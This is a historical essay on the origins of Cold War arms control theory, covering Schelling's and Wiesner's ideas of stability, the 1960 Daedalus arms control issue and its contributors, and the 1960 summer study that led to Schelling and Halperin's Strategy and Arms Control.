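Wohlstetter was drafting "The Delicate Balance of Terror" at RAND during the same months. The phrase "balance of terror" came from the Canadian diplomat Lester Pearson, who in 1955 adapted a remark by Churchill. Wohlstetter added "delicate" because he thought most people in the West had relaxed too soon after the shock of Sputnik. In the final version he wrote that it took great ingenuity and realism to devise a stable equilibrium, by which he meant forces that could survive a first strike. Schelling was among the first to receive the paper when it circulated in October 1958.

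In December Schelling used the word in Wohlstetter's sense. In his second paper on surprise attack, also in the book, he called a balance stable only if both countries had a secure second strike. The April paper was about how two countries' alert rules react to each other, and it had not distinguished between first and second strikes. The December paper was about how many weapons would survive an attack. By 1959, in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen were asking whether many hardened missiles would be enough to assure "a stable deterrent".

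The newer meaning changed how strategists judged weapons. Schelling wrote that schemes against surprise attack aimed first to protect weapons, not people. He called a missile that could hit only cities "profoundly defensive" because it gave its owner no reason to strike first, whereas one accurate enough to destroy other missiles created a temptation to do so. He found undetectable submarines reassuring, and thought the United States should perhaps not even wish to be the only country that had them.

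He also showed that a larger force could be more stable than a small one. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target:

- If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy must destroy half of them and needs about 200.
- If it has 400, the enemy must destroy three quarters. That takes two shots at each, or about 800 missiles.
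- If it has 800, the enemy must destroy seven eighths. That takes three shots at each, or about 2,400 missiles.

An attacker with the same number of missiles as its victim could only just succeed in the first case. In the third case it would need three times as many, which would be harder to build in secret. Schelling added that the example was too simple to be a strong argument for an arms race. It assumed that the attacker could not see which missiles the first shots had destroyed. But the example refuted the general claim that fewer weapons always make war less likely.

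### Did the idea need Keynes?

The political scientist Robert Jervis and the historian Marc Trachtenberg treated stability as following from the logic of vulnerable forces. On their view, anyone who thought through the danger of exposed missiles would see the value of protecting them, so it makes little difference which textbook Schelling had learned from.

The dates support them on the substance. Wohlstetter and two colleagues had described how vulnerable American bomber bases were in a RAND report in September 1956, a year and a half before Schelling's paper. They did not need a theory of equilibrium to recommend protecting the bombers. Schelling's own formula shows that secure forces also produce the stability of the April model. If each country is sure it can retaliate, a surprise attack brings no advantage and h is zero. It is then not worth accepting any risk of false alarm to get better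 warning, and the spiral stops.

But the logic did not settle what "stability" should mean. The physicist C. W. Sherwin, whose work Schelling admired, had written in 1956 of a "truly stable state". According to Wilson, this was a state in which a country's own cities and forces were safe and its adversary's were vulnerable. By Wohlstetter's standard that would be dangerous, because the adversary would have a strong reason to fire first in a crisis. Game theorists also call mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma stable, although both players would do better if they cooperated.

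Wilson is therefore right that the concept of stability had a particular history, even though the argument for protecting missiles did not depend on the concept. He also holds that strategists took it up so quickly because it justified the deployments they already preferred. The 1956 report shows that, at RAND, the preference came before the concept. Although that does not make the policy wrong, it explains why the strategists adopted Schelling's word but ignored his proposal to abolish warning systems, which went against the accepted wisdom at RAND.

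### Wiesner's feedback system

Wiesner came to the problem from control engineering, the design of systems that measure their own results and correct them. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with the setting and turns the heating on or off. In his Stanford talk, Wilson contrasted the "static stability of deterrence" that the strategists preferred with Wiesner's plan to correct the arms race through "long-term dynamic feedback".

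Engineers distinguish between feedback that amplifies a disturbance, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, and feedback that reduces it, as in a thermostat. In Schelling's model, alarms amplify each other, and he asked how strong this effect could be before the system went out of control. Wiesner saw amplification in the arms race, where each country's inventions drove what he called "twin spirals of invention and production". He wanted an agreement that would reduce disturbances instead.

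"Comprehensive Arms-Limitation Systems", Wiesner's essay in the 1960 issue of Daedalus, describes such an agreement without using the word "feedback". The two countries would first set limits on their forces and admit some inspectors, who would check the declared weapons and search for hidden ones. As inspection reduced the number of missiles a country could hide, the two governments would lower the limits and let inspection expand. Wiesner wanted them to agree in advance on how they would adjust both forces and inspection.

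The smallest safe force depends on how many missiles the other country could hide. Suppose each country wants 50 missiles to survive an attack by all of the other's declared and hidden missiles, and each attacking missile has a 40 per cent chance of destroying its target. If inspectors could miss 200 hidden missiles, each country would need about 156 declared ones. If they could miss only 100, it would need about 123, and if only 20, about 91. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Wiesner's point that the better the inspection, the smaller a safe force can be.

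In Wiesner's own example, each side had 200 missiles in concrete shelters. An attacker whose missiles had a median miss of one mile would need 1,000 of them for a 90 per cent chance of leaving no more than ten of the other side's missiles intact. A country that had agreed to keep 200 would therefore have to build 800 more in secret, and Wiesner thought that even a modest inspection effort would detect this. He warned that such calculations depended heavily on estimates of accuracy, which were hard to get and would change. By the same arithmetic, about 300 missiles would be enough if the median miss fell to half a mile.

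Wiesner proposed four phases:

1. The governments would negotiate force levels, inspection and a timetable.
2. Over perhaps three years, each would reduce its deterrent to between 100 and 400 large nuclear weapons, with missiles or aircraft to carry them. Surplus weapons would go into depots under international supervision, so that their owners could take them back if the agreement failed. Later the governments would destroy them.
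3. They would cut the deterrent further and create a modest international security force.
4. Once that force had earned enough confidence, they would give up all military forces except those needed for internal order.

He admitted that his figures were not based on adequate study, but they had some support from separate studies by the US Army and Navy. Those studies had found that 200 relatively secure missiles would be an adequate deterrent even without an agreement.

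Wiesner argued that a comprehensive plan might be easier to negotiate than a series of small ones. A government that expects a limit to last forever will examine every small disadvantage in it, but it can accept some imbalance for a few years if the limit is one step in an agreed plan. Different kinds of inspection would also support each other, since a country trying to cheat would have to hide both warheads and the missiles to carry them. And inspection of agreed limits would not need to be fast, as Kistiakowsky had pointed out to Eisenhower after Geneva.

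The plan's weakness was that feedback requires measurement, and in 1960 nobody could measure nuclear stockpiles well. Wiesner reported that if inspectors estimated past production by physical methods alone, the uncertainty would be between 50 and 500 large weapons. At the upper end, a country could hide more weapons than his plan allowed it to keep. He hoped that further research and interviews with the people who had made the weapons would reduce the uncertainty, and he wanted to keep a small deterrent until they did.

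Governments also do not respond to measurements as a heating system does. Wiesner had seen officials in Washington interpret each Soviet proposal in the most threatening way, and he assumed Soviet officials did the same. Either side could treat a doubtful inspection report this way. A false report of cheating might then start a new round of weapons building, and the system he meant to calm the arms race would amplify it.

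### Missile numbers, inspection and deep cuts

Wiesner accepted the strategists' kind of stability. His plan depended on protected missiles, and he agreed that larger forces were more stable and easier to inspect. But he saw risks that Schelling's arithmetic left out. More weapons meant more chances of an accident, and countries without nuclear weapons might not tolerate large arsenals indefinitely. He regarded mutual deterrence as a possible "transient phase" on the way to disarmament.

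How small the forces could become depended partly on a judgement about what would deter Soviet leaders. Some students of Soviet policy thought these leaders would sacrifice a third of their people for world domination, and Wiesner calculated that deterring such leaders would require one or two hundred surviving missiles. He thought this view extreme and believed the present leaders would hold back if they expected any missiles at all to survive, unless they faced a very serious threat themselves. In the example with 20 hidden missiles, a country would need about 25 missiles for ten to survive, compared with 91 for 50 to survive.

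Inspection also plays a different role under each idea. For a strategist, a missile is safest when the enemy cannot find it, so a hidden submarine is close to ideal. In Wiesner's system, a missile that inspectors cannot count is a problem because it adds to the number a country might be hiding. A partial solution is to count missiles as they leave the factory and then let the country hide them. Wiesner proposed that inspectors examine factories and production records, but this could not account for missiles that a country had made and hidden before the inspectors arrived.

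Schelling and Wiesner had different priorities on missile defence. Schelling thought a defence with a 50 per cent chance of saving Chicago was discouraging, but that one able to save a large part of the American retaliatory force might be well worth having. Wiesner, in Daedalus, wanted the agreement to forbid any highly effective defence against missiles, because it would upset the balance between small forces. A defence that could stop 50 missiles would matter little to a country with 800 surviving missiles, but would leave a country with only 50 unable to retaliate.

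In 1960 a strategist and a follower of Wiesner could have supported the same first treaty, with perhaps 200 to 400 protected missiles on each side, but they would have disagreed about what should follow. If both countries then built up to 800, Schelling's example suggests that each would be safer from a first strike, while by Wiesner's standard the system would have failed to correct the arms race. Schelling had already asked in December 1958 whether protecting retaliatory forces could really be a step towards eliminating them, or was a compromise that accepted mutual deterrence as the best stability available.

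## The Daedalus issue of autumn 1960

Schelling and Wiesner each wrote an essay for the special issue of Daedalus on arms control, which came out in September 1960. The issue ran to about 400 pages, and its 21 contributors included a geochemist, a psychoanalyst and a senator. The editors wanted a handbook, but the contributors disagreed about nuclear testing, secrecy, battlefield nuclear weapons and whether the United States should make the first move towards disarmament.

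### How the editors made it

Gerald Holton, the Harvard physicist who edited Daedalus, decided on the issue after reading a draft essay by Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American atomic bomb project. Szilard imagined a world in which nuclear powers settled their disputes by destroying cities on an announced schedule. Daedalus was a quarterly and could not print the essay soon enough, so Holton gave the next free issue to the whole subject of arms control. Holton (1960) told Szilard in a letter of 25 May that the essay had "triggered the chain of events". Szilard had just complained on television that the subject had no source book.

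Holton thought the field had become ready only in late 1959, when he noticed that professional discussion was improving in quality and quantity. He formed a guest board of ten, including himself, with Wiesner as chairman. Nine worked at Harvard or MIT, and the tenth was William Fox, a political scientist at Columbia. Brennan became guest editor and drew up the table of contents with the board's advice. Seven board members also wrote essays, so a third of the authors came from the group that chose them.

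The authors circulated their drafts before the conference, held at the Academy's house on 20 and 21 May. The discussion continued by post, and several authors rewrote their essays substantially. Some of these exchanges appear in print. In one, Bernhard Bechhoefer, who had written on atomic law, showed the physicist Edward Teller that the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency already obliged some countries to disclose information.

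Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, distinguished three kinds of deterrence: deterrence of a direct nuclear attack, of extreme provocations such as an invasion of Western Europe, and of moderate provocations. Brennan divided the extreme provocations into nuclear and non-nuclear ones, because he thought the United States should meet a conventional invasion with conventional forces. As editor, he added a note to Kahn's essay explaining where they differed.

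### The contributors

The table lists the natural scientists, mathematicians and engineers first, then the authors from social science, law and area studies, then the journalists and politicians, and finally two people with mixed backgrounds.

| Author | Discipline or occupation | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Jerome Wiesner | Electrical engineering | Foreword; comprehensive arms limitation |
| Donald Brennan | Mathematics | Setting and goals of arms control |
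| Edward Teller | Physics | Feasibility of arms control; openness |
| Paul Doty | Chemistry | Smaller powers |
| Bernard Feld | Physics | Inspection techniques |
| Harrison Brown | Geochemistry | Tasks for a world without war |
| Robert Bowie | Law and international relations | Basic requirements |
| Henry Kissinger | Government | Limited war, conventional or nuclear |
| A. Doak Barnett | China studies | Including Communist China |
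| Kenneth Boulding | Economics | Domestic implications |
| Louis Sohn | International law | Adjudication and enforcement |
| Thomas Schelling | Economics | Reciprocal measures |
| Ithiel de Sola Pool | Political science | Public opinion |
| William Fox | International relations | Political and diplomatic prerequisites |
| Erich Fromm | Psychology and psychoanalysis | Unilateral disarmament |
| Arthur Larson | Law | World law |
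| William Frye | Journalism | Recent proposals and agreements |
| Saville Davis | Journalism | Recent American policy making |
| Hubert Humphrey | Politics (US senator) | Government organisation |
| Herman Kahn | Physics and strategic analysis | Hazards of the arms race |
| Christopher Wright | Law school research and physics | Critical bibliography |

That makes six scientists, ten people from social science, law or area studies, three journalists or politicians, and two mixed cases, Kahn and Wright. Kahn had trained as a physicist but appears in the issue's notes as a strategic analyst and military planner. Wright had held a research post at a law school before working on bomb and reactor design at Los Alamos.

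Some of the other labels are debatable too. Bowie had run policy planning at the State Department, Larson had directed the United States Information Agency, and Barnett had worked as a journalist and in diplomacy. If those three count as officials or journalists, and Kahn and Wright as scientists, the scientists outnumber the social scientists eight to seven. Both groups were well represented in the issue under either classification.

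### Scientists on politics, social scientists on weapons

Several contributors did not follow the division of labor one might expect, in which scientists explain what instruments could detect and social scientists explain what governments would accept. Feld on inspection and Sohn on adjudication did follow it. So did Pool, who argued, in a passage excerpted in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Arms Control in Dædalus*, that an arms limitation system should deliberately use propaganda as an instrument of control.

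Doty, a chemist, asked whether smaller countries would gain anything from nuclear weapons. He began with the Academy's technical finding that twelve countries, including France, could soon start a successful weapons programme and that eight more could follow. Most of his argument was about strategy and national pride. Britain had just scrapped its Blue Streak rocket after spending more than £100 million on it, because it would have been obsolete before anyone could test it. He argued that a small arsenal could not seriously threaten the Soviet Union or the United States but could alarm the neighbours, as France would predictably have been alarmed if Spain had become the fourth nuclear power in its place.

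He expected prestige to tempt governments more than security would. He drew on his own subject mainly when he suggested that small countries might defend their borders with chemical agents that disabled people without killing them. In a note, he warned that this might encourage the large powers to expand their work on chemical weapons.

Barnett, the China specialist, had to weigh technical evidence, sifting reports about reactors and rocket bases to judge how soon China might have a bomb. One American magazine, citing experts in Hong Kong, predicted a Chinese test in late 1961 or early 1962. Barnett found such reports difficult to evaluate, and China did not test a bomb until October 1964.

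Disciplines did not predict opinions either. Teller, a physicist who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, wanted small nuclear weapons for limited wars. He thought small, dispersed units could use them to offset the larger Soviet armies, and that such a war could stay limited if both sides limited its aims and area. Kissinger, a political scientist, had favoured a similar strategy in 1957, but in Daedalus he wrote that he had changed his mind. After fifteen years, the American armed services still could not agree on what a limited nuclear war would be. They usually settled disputes about targets by letting each service destroy whatever it considered essential, which might make a "limited" war indistinguishable from an unlimited one. Kissinger now thought conventional rearmament might be the best way to achieve nuclear arms control. Doty, a chemist, and Brennan, a mathematician, also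 preferred conventional forces.

### Schelling on restraint without trust

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (reprinted in 2005), Schelling argued that the two powers could cooperate on weapons without disarming or trusting each other. Ancient rulers who hated each other had exchanged hostages and drunk wine from the same glass. He thought openly admitting distrust might even help, because pretending to trust an enemy made it harder to see what the two sides had in common.

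He asked which inventions both countries might wish had turned out differently. If both wished radar had a longer range, each could let the other build observation posts on its soil. If both feared that missiles would become accurate enough to destroy protected missile sites, they could ban the tests that would show an attacker how well its weapons worked against them.

Cooperation did not always need a treaty, either. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 without signing an agreement. Schelling thought that each held back partly because it expected the others to resume if it did. He saw similar restraint in the lines that patrolling bombers did not cross and in the care the United States and the Soviet Union took to keep their troops from fighting each other. He also suspected that the American government was averse to civil defence partly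 because it feared starting a new kind of arms race.

Such unwritten limits last longer if they are simple. Each side can recognise a rule against using any nuclear weapons in a limited war, but could easily misread a rule that allowed weapons of some sizes or their use against some targets.

Schelling also thought that better information could slow the arms race. In an invented example, two countries have 100 missiles each, and each feels safe as long as its rival has no more than twice as many as it does. If each knows the other's number, neither needs to build more. But if each country's highest believable estimate of its rival's missiles is four times the true number, the first must allow for 400 and will build up to 200. The second must then allow for 800 and will build up to 400, and so on without limit. The race starts only if the highest believable estimate is more than twice the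 true number.

Schelling's more unusual proposals concerned crises and war. The United States could let Soviet observers live near important sites, where they could report home at once if Moscow had a false alarm. The two countries could also prepare ways to end a nuclear war before they ran out of weapons. Schelling pointed out that even unconditional surrender might be impossible if a government could not prove that it had given up its missiles.

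He admitted several difficulties. A satellite that gives warning of an attack one year may help an attacker choose targets the next, so a good agreement can quickly become a bad one. A single measure may favour one country too much, though the advantages are more likely to balance in a package of measures. He also did not know whether Soviet leaders wanted this kind of cooperation at all.

### Teller on openness

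Teller did not believe in a restraint that nobody could check. A country could reduce the ground shaking from a nuclear test by a factor of 300 by setting off the weapon in a large underground cavity. A 20-kiloton explosion, about the size of the Nagasaki bomb, would then register like one of about 67 tons. By his account, monitoring the Soviet Union alone for muffled explosions above 20 kilotons would take 600 seismic stations, and inspectors might have to make many visits a day. A country could also test a bomb in space, as far away as the sun.

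Teller argued that better detection instruments would help only if methods of concealment did not improve. He compared studying detection alone to practising chess under a rule that black may not move. The United States had spent about $20 million on detection and only $3 million on concealment, yet concealment had advanced faster. He concluded that a test ban would bind democracies, which could not organise secret tests, and leave dictatorships free to cheat.

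Teller took his alternative from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had urged governments to abandon scientific secrecy. If everyone could exchange information freely, countries would find it very hard to hide weapons programmes. Teller wanted the United States to give up technical secrecy gradually and press other countries to do the same. He conceded that full openness would require the Soviet Union to stop being a police state, so his plan put off most arms control until after that change, when it would be easiest.

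Teller and Schelling disagreed about what keeps a country from cheating. Teller focused on what the Soviet Union could do without being caught, and Schelling on what it would gain if the Americans responded in kind. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had probably kept to the moratorium, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise. Teller said there was no objective evidence that it had stopped testing. The moratorium lasted nearly three years without inspection, and it ended because the Soviet Union openly resumed testing in September 1961, not because of secret cheating.

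Teller and Schelling also disagreed about whether more nuclear tests would make war less likely. Teller argued that tests would produce lighter warheads and therefore smaller, more mobile missiles, so a secure second-strike force would cost a fraction of what it did then. Schelling thought this was far from obvious, since tests could also improve weapons for a first strike, and he complained that the public had barely discussed the question. Teller had a professional stake, because a ban would stop his laboratory's experiments, but he and Schelling both judged testing by its effect on stability.

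### Kahn on the hazards of the arms race

Kahn began with an imaginary weapon he called the Doomsday Machine. A country spends perhaps $10 billion to build a device that can destroy all life on earth, and connects it to a computer that sets it off if five nuclear bombs explode over the United States.

Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable. A doomsday machine would probably beat every existing weapon on the first five qualities. It fails on the sixth because, if deterrence breaks down, it kills everyone and nobody can stop it. Kahn was criticizing the habit of judging weapons only by how well they deter. He thought Americans and their allies would reluctantly accept a risk of 100 or 200 million deaths if deterrence failed, but not of one or two billion.

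He then described five ways in which a nuclear war might start, roughly in order of likelihood:

1. An accident, a false alarm or an unauthorised attack could set off a war.
2. Each government could commit itself to standing firm in the hope that the other would back down.
3. A government could calculate that war was its least bad choice.
4. A small conflict could grow.
5. A third country could draw the two powers into a war for its own purposes.

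Kahn doubted that the risk of accidental war was higher than 1 in 10 a year, but thought that even 1 in 100 would be unacceptable over the long run. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war in fifty years is about 39 per cent.

To show how a war might start by calculation, Kahn supposed that the Soviet Union secretly had 300 missiles and aimed six at each of 50 American bomber bases, and that each missile had an even chance of working. Each base would have a 1 in 64 chance of surviving. Kahn put the chance of destroying all 50 at better than even, but on his numbers it is about 45 per cent. In practice an attacker could not predict the result so exactly, but he feared that a government might trust the arithmetic anyway.

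Kahn's main objection to ambitious agreements was the speed of technical change. By his count, there was a revolution in weapons about every five years. In 1951 most planners still thought atomic bombs were too scarce to use on airfields, and American bombers had almost no protection. Inspectors then might have shown Stalin how easily he could destroy the bombers. Kahn thought the United States would have had to rearm somewhat before it could safely even discuss controlling surprise attack.

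He also warned that the worst moment might come a year or two after an agreement collapsed, when one country had rearmed faster than the other. Wiesner's plan to cut forces over several years would have to survive both dangers. Even so, Kahn believed some arms control was necessary to avoid a catastrophe by 1975. He and Teller, who both wanted stronger defences, also thought lasting peace might eventually require some form of world authority.

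### Fromm on moving first

In "The Case for Unilateral Disarmament", Fromm proposed that the United States take limited first steps toward disarmament without waiting for a guarantee that the other side would reciprocate. Despite the essay's title, he did not ask the country to give up all its weapons at once.

Fromm's approach was closer to Schelling's than the titles of their papers suggest. Schelling imagined that the United States might stop arguing about a measure, "simply do it and dare the other side to do likewise". But he would continue only while the Soviet Union matched it, and his measures might include building more submarines, whereas Fromm wanted steps towards disarmament. They also disagreed about the cause of the danger. Fromm mainly blamed suspicion, while Schelling blamed weapons that gave an advantage to whoever fired first, and he expected distrust to continue.

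Other contributors rejected unilateral disarmament. Brennan wrote that it might keep Americans alive, but that they would probably lose their political independence and their standard of living. Teller conceded that no one could logically refute a person who preferred surrender to the risk of nuclear war. But he argued that the choice was less stark than it seemed, because spending $40 billion on shelters would do much to ensure the nation's survival.

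Fromm's essay was among the "major issues and problems" in the draft contents that Holton sent Szilard in May, but it came near the end of the printed issue, under "related techniques and issues".

### Who was missing

The board chose authors who would represent American points of view. Holton's main reason was that the president's advisers and the Senate would have to accept any treaty. He conceded that including foreign authors would have sharpened the disagreements. The board selected for viewpoint rather than birthplace, and Teller, Kissinger, Sohn, Fromm and Boulding all came from Europe.

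The draft contents also included a section of foreign comment. Victor Weisskopf, the physicist who had shown Szilard's draft to Holton, was to edit the section, and the list of possible commentators included Bertrand Russell, the French strategist Raymond Aron and three Soviet experts. By press time, Holton had postponed these comments to the next issue, so readers of the autumn issue got Soviet views only through American authors.

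Kahn quoted a Soviet warning that deserved more attention. In April 1958, the same month as Schelling's first paper on surprise attack, the Soviet diplomat Arkady Sobolev told the United Nations Security Council what might happen if the United States and the Soviet Union both sent up bombers after false alarms. The two air fleets would see each other over the Arctic, and each would conclude that a real attack had begun. Schelling was trying to model the same kind of spiral at RAND.

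All 21 contributors were men. Of the 33 people Holton thanked as consultants or conference participants, only Betty Goetz was recognisably a woman. Katharine Strelsky worked on the issue as the journal's assistant editor.

No serving officer wrote an essay, so the officers who had objected in 1958 to limits on bombers and missiles did not make their case in the issue themselves. Holton did thank two colonels, Richard Leghorn and Kent Parrot. The lack of an officer's essay was awkward for Schelling, who hoped the armed services would eventually support arms control. Kahn's experience suggests that officers might have been more cautious than some of the scientists. In two years of briefings about the Doomsday Machine, he found that senior officers and civilians rejected it, and that the few people it attracted were mostly scientists and engineers.

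The issue also lost an essay by the steel executive Clarence Randall, who was to have explained how American business could help stabilise a world without arms. That left Boulding's as the only essay devoted to the domestic effects of arms control. Wright's bibliography shows that the subject was being actively discussed. Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, had suggested that if political resistance blocked public works, the country might need some equally "wasteful" production to replace military spending.

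### The book and its reputation

Brennan turned the issue into a 475-page book, *Arms control, disarmament, and national security*, which George Braziller published in 1961. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which published the issue, reports in *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security* that President Kennedy called the issue the "Bible" on the subject, but does not say when or to whom. However, Kennedy did make Wiesner his science adviser in 1961.

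Thirty years later the physicist Ashton Carter, a future secretary of defense, looked back on the issue in another *Daedalus* article, *Emerging Themes in Nuclear Arms Control*. He wrote that the ideas of 1960 seemed obvious in retrospect, and summed them up as the view that military rivals can usually agree on changes that make both safer, once each gives up hope of winning an advantage but fears that the other might win one. This is a fair account of Schelling's essay. But Teller doubted that the Soviet Union would keep such agreements, Kahn feared that new weapons would overtake them, and Fromm thought that the United States had to act before it could reach any.

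## The 1960 summer study and the first books

While revising their essays, several of the Daedalus authors also met at an estate outside Boston for the Summer Study on Arms Control. The study produced two short books in 1961. One, *Strategy and Arms Control* by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, became the field's basic text. That year in London, Hedley Bull, an Australian who taught international relations, published a book that was equally sceptical of general disarmament but put far more weight on politics as the cause of arms races.

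### Who ran the summer study

The Academy ran the summer study as part of the project on arms limitation that it had begun in 1958. Boyd (2022), in *From the Archives*, describes a series of meetings in the summer and autumn of 1960 at Endicott House, an MIT estate. Josephine Brewer, who worked for the Academy, kept some pencil sketches from the meetings, one of which has the project's initials and the date 12 July on the back. The government had received a proposal for something similar from the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1959.

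Many writers call the 1960 summer study the Harvard–MIT summer study, including the historian David Atkinson in *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control* (Weatherhead Center for International Affairs) and Francis Gavin in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. But library catalogues describe Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) and Frisch's *Arms Reduction* (1961) as based on discussions at the Academy's summer study, and the Academy published the working papers. The Harvard–MIT name probably stuck because many participants taught at those universities, which also started a joint seminar on the same subject that autumn.

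It is less clear who paid for the summer study. Atkinson credits Harvard, MIT and the Ford Foundation with supporting Schelling and Halperin's book, but they may not have paid for the summer meetings. The Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation in New York, published both books, so it probably backed the study too.

The Academy was responsible for both the study and the Daedalus issue, but they were independent projects. They shared many people, including Wiesner, Feld, Brennan, Schelling and the international lawyer Louis Sohn. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, also lists the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf and RAND's Henry Rowen in *Endless Summer* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). Krepon traces Brennan's edited book to the summer study too, but its core was the Daedalus issue. In *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019),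 he notes that Brennan listed only two women among the participants, Nancy Hoepli and Miriam Salpeter.

### The working papers

The Academy collected the study's seminar notes, rough calculations and short papers in a cheaply produced volume that few people have seen. In one presentation, John Phelps argued that complete disarmament might create a situation the United States could hardly control. He also did not expect an arms race to settle down by itself, except perhaps for a time. He preferred an agreement under which each country kept forces that could survive an attack and punish the attacker, but were not "suicidal".

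Schelling was more hopeful about some arms races. According to the notes, he said that a race might have no limit if each country was preparing to strike first, but might level off if each was building forces to retaliate.

A simple example shows why. Suppose each country wants two missiles for every one its rival has, hoping to destroy them all in a first strike. If one country has 100, the other builds 200, the first builds 400, and the race never ends. Now suppose each country wants just enough missiles for 50 to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has a 40 per cent chance of destroying its target. A country whose rival has 50 missiles needs 70. The rival then needs 78, the first country needs about 81, and both stop at about 83.

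The stability condition in Schelling's 1958 paper leads to the same conclusion. Countries that want to strike first add two missiles for each one the other side adds, so the product of the slopes is 4, above the limit of 1. Countries that only want to retaliate add 0.4 of a missile, so the product is 0.16.

Schelling concluded that the two governments should first see whether they could agree to damp down the arms race and understand each other's programmes, not just look for an ideal number of weapons. This brought him closer to Wiesner, who wanted to stabilise the arms race as well as deterrence.

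Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, explained how restraint might work without a written agreement. He pointed out that some legal rules are vague on purpose. The law against disorderly conduct does not list every forbidden act, and Fisher thought it worked better for that reason. A country could also create a norm by behaving consistently, even if it never stated the rule. If most countries did the same, the practice would become a custom, and a government that broke it would face some of the same consequences as one that broke a binding rule.

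Schelling had argued in Daedalus that unwritten limits should be simple, so that neither side could misread them. Fisher's example depends on police and courts, which decide what counts as disorderly and give people a reason to avoid borderline conduct. Two nuclear powers have no judge, and one may see a breach where the other sees permitted behaviour. Schelling's advice seems safer for limits in wartime, when a misreading could be fatal. Fisher's idea suits peacetime habits better, since governments then have time to complain and explain themselves.

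### The autumn seminar

Halperin was a young political scientist who had studied nuclear strategy at Yale, where he met Schelling at a talk. Schelling brought him to Harvard. According to Krepon, Halperin kept pressing Schelling to write a primer on the whole subject, because the existing essays dealt with parts of it in detail. Schelling eventually agreed to write it with him, and Brennan helped them.

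They wrote in the autumn of 1960 and tried out chapters on members of the new Harvard–MIT Joint Arms Control Seminar. Atkinson names five members who soon joined the Kennedy administration:

- McGeorge Bundy, a Harvard dean, became the president's national security adviser.
- Walt Rostow, an economic historian at MIT, became Bundy's deputy.
- Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist, joined Bundy's staff.
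- Henry Rowen went to the Defense Department.
- Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, became the State Department's legal adviser.

Kennedy won the election in November, while the book was still in progress, and some of the colleagues commenting on it would be running parts of the government a few months later.

### The argument of *Strategy and Arms Control*

The book has only 148 pages. Schelling and Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, and gave it three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limit the scope and violence of any war that happens. Like Brennan, they counted tacit restraint and even increases in some weapons as arms control. They also included steps that one government took on its own.

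In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguishes two claims behind Schelling and Halperin's definition: that hostile countries have interests in common, and that they nearly always have important ones in military policy itself. Even firm anti-communists accepted that Washington and Moscow could negotiate about some things. But most people thought their interests conflicted most over weapons, and with McCarthyism a recent memory, anyone who said otherwise risked looking soft on communism.

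Schelling and Halperin also held that arms control and military strategy should have substantially the same aims. This surprised disarmers as much as the idea of shared interests with the Soviet Union surprised military officers. Their view follows if a country's forces exist mainly to prevent war. For example, a general who wants American missiles to survive an attack and a negotiator who wants neither side to gain by firing first can both recommend putting the missiles in silos.

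Both claims depend on a view of how a nuclear war might start. Schelling and Halperin called military technology and military expectations "a main determinant of the likelihood of war". They thought the worst feature of the weapons of the time was the advantage they might give to the side that started a war.

Halperin described one way this could happen in an interview for The Harvard Crimson's *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat* (1961). Suppose an accident in country A looks like an attack by country B:

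1. A may know that it was only an accident.
2. B can't be sure that A knows, and will probably assume that A is about to retaliate.
3. B therefore has a reason to attack at once, although it did nothing wrong.
4. A can foresee this, so it has to act as if B had really attacked.

In this sequence, better information does not help A, because the danger comes from what B expects A to do. Halperin proposed that both countries have forces that were safe from attack and slow to react. Each could then wait, and would know that the other could too. He thought this was probably safer than total disarmament.

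He and Schelling set no final goal for arms control. They wrote that people knew too much to lose the ability to destroy themselves, and that keeping this ability under control was "the eternal challenge". If two countries had no missiles but still knew how to build them, whichever rearmed first would have an enormous advantage.

The book discussed restraint without a treaty at length. A government could hold back a weapon and promise to keep doing so if its rival did the same. Suppose the United States could afford 100 more missiles next year but decides not to build them. This gives the Soviet Union a reason to hold back only if Soviet leaders can see that the missiles have not been built and believe that the Americans would build them if the Soviet Union went ahead with its own. If they think the Americans won't build the missiles whatever happens, they can gain an advantage by building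 more themselves.

This is the logic of deterrence applied to a promise. Jervis points out that in both cases a country has to convince its rival that it will act if, and only if, the rival takes a particular action. The shared logic helps explain why so many people who worked on deterrence also took up arms control.

### When the aims conflict

The three aims can conflict. In Schelling's earlier arithmetic, 800 missiles were safer from a first strike than 200, so preventing war conflicted with limiting its cost. A harder question is whether the United States should want Soviet missiles to be safe from attack.

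If the United States aims to avoid war, it should want Soviet missiles to be safe from attack, because safe missiles reduce the pressure on both sides to fire first. But if a war starts anyway, every Soviet missile that the Americans can't destroy on the ground may kill people in an American city. Someone who wants to limit the violence of a war therefore has a reason to want Soviet missiles to be vulnerable.

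Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war would kill 5 million Americans if the United States could destroy most Soviet missiles before launch, and 50 million if it could not. If leaving the missiles exposed means a 20 per cent chance of war over ten years, expected American deaths are 1 million. Protecting the missiles lowers that number only if it brings the chance of war below 2 per cent. Nobody could estimate such probabilities well in 1961, so the choice depended on what a person thought was most likely to cause a war.

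Jervis found that the early literature seldom said outright that the United States would be better off if Soviet forces were hard to destroy. Halperin came close in his interview, as Schelling had in his 1958 remark about submarines. But Jervis is right that the early writers did little to compare the danger of a mutual first strike with other dangers. Schelling and Halperin called that danger the most mischievous feature of the *weapons*, which leaves open whether something other than weapons was more likely to cause a war.

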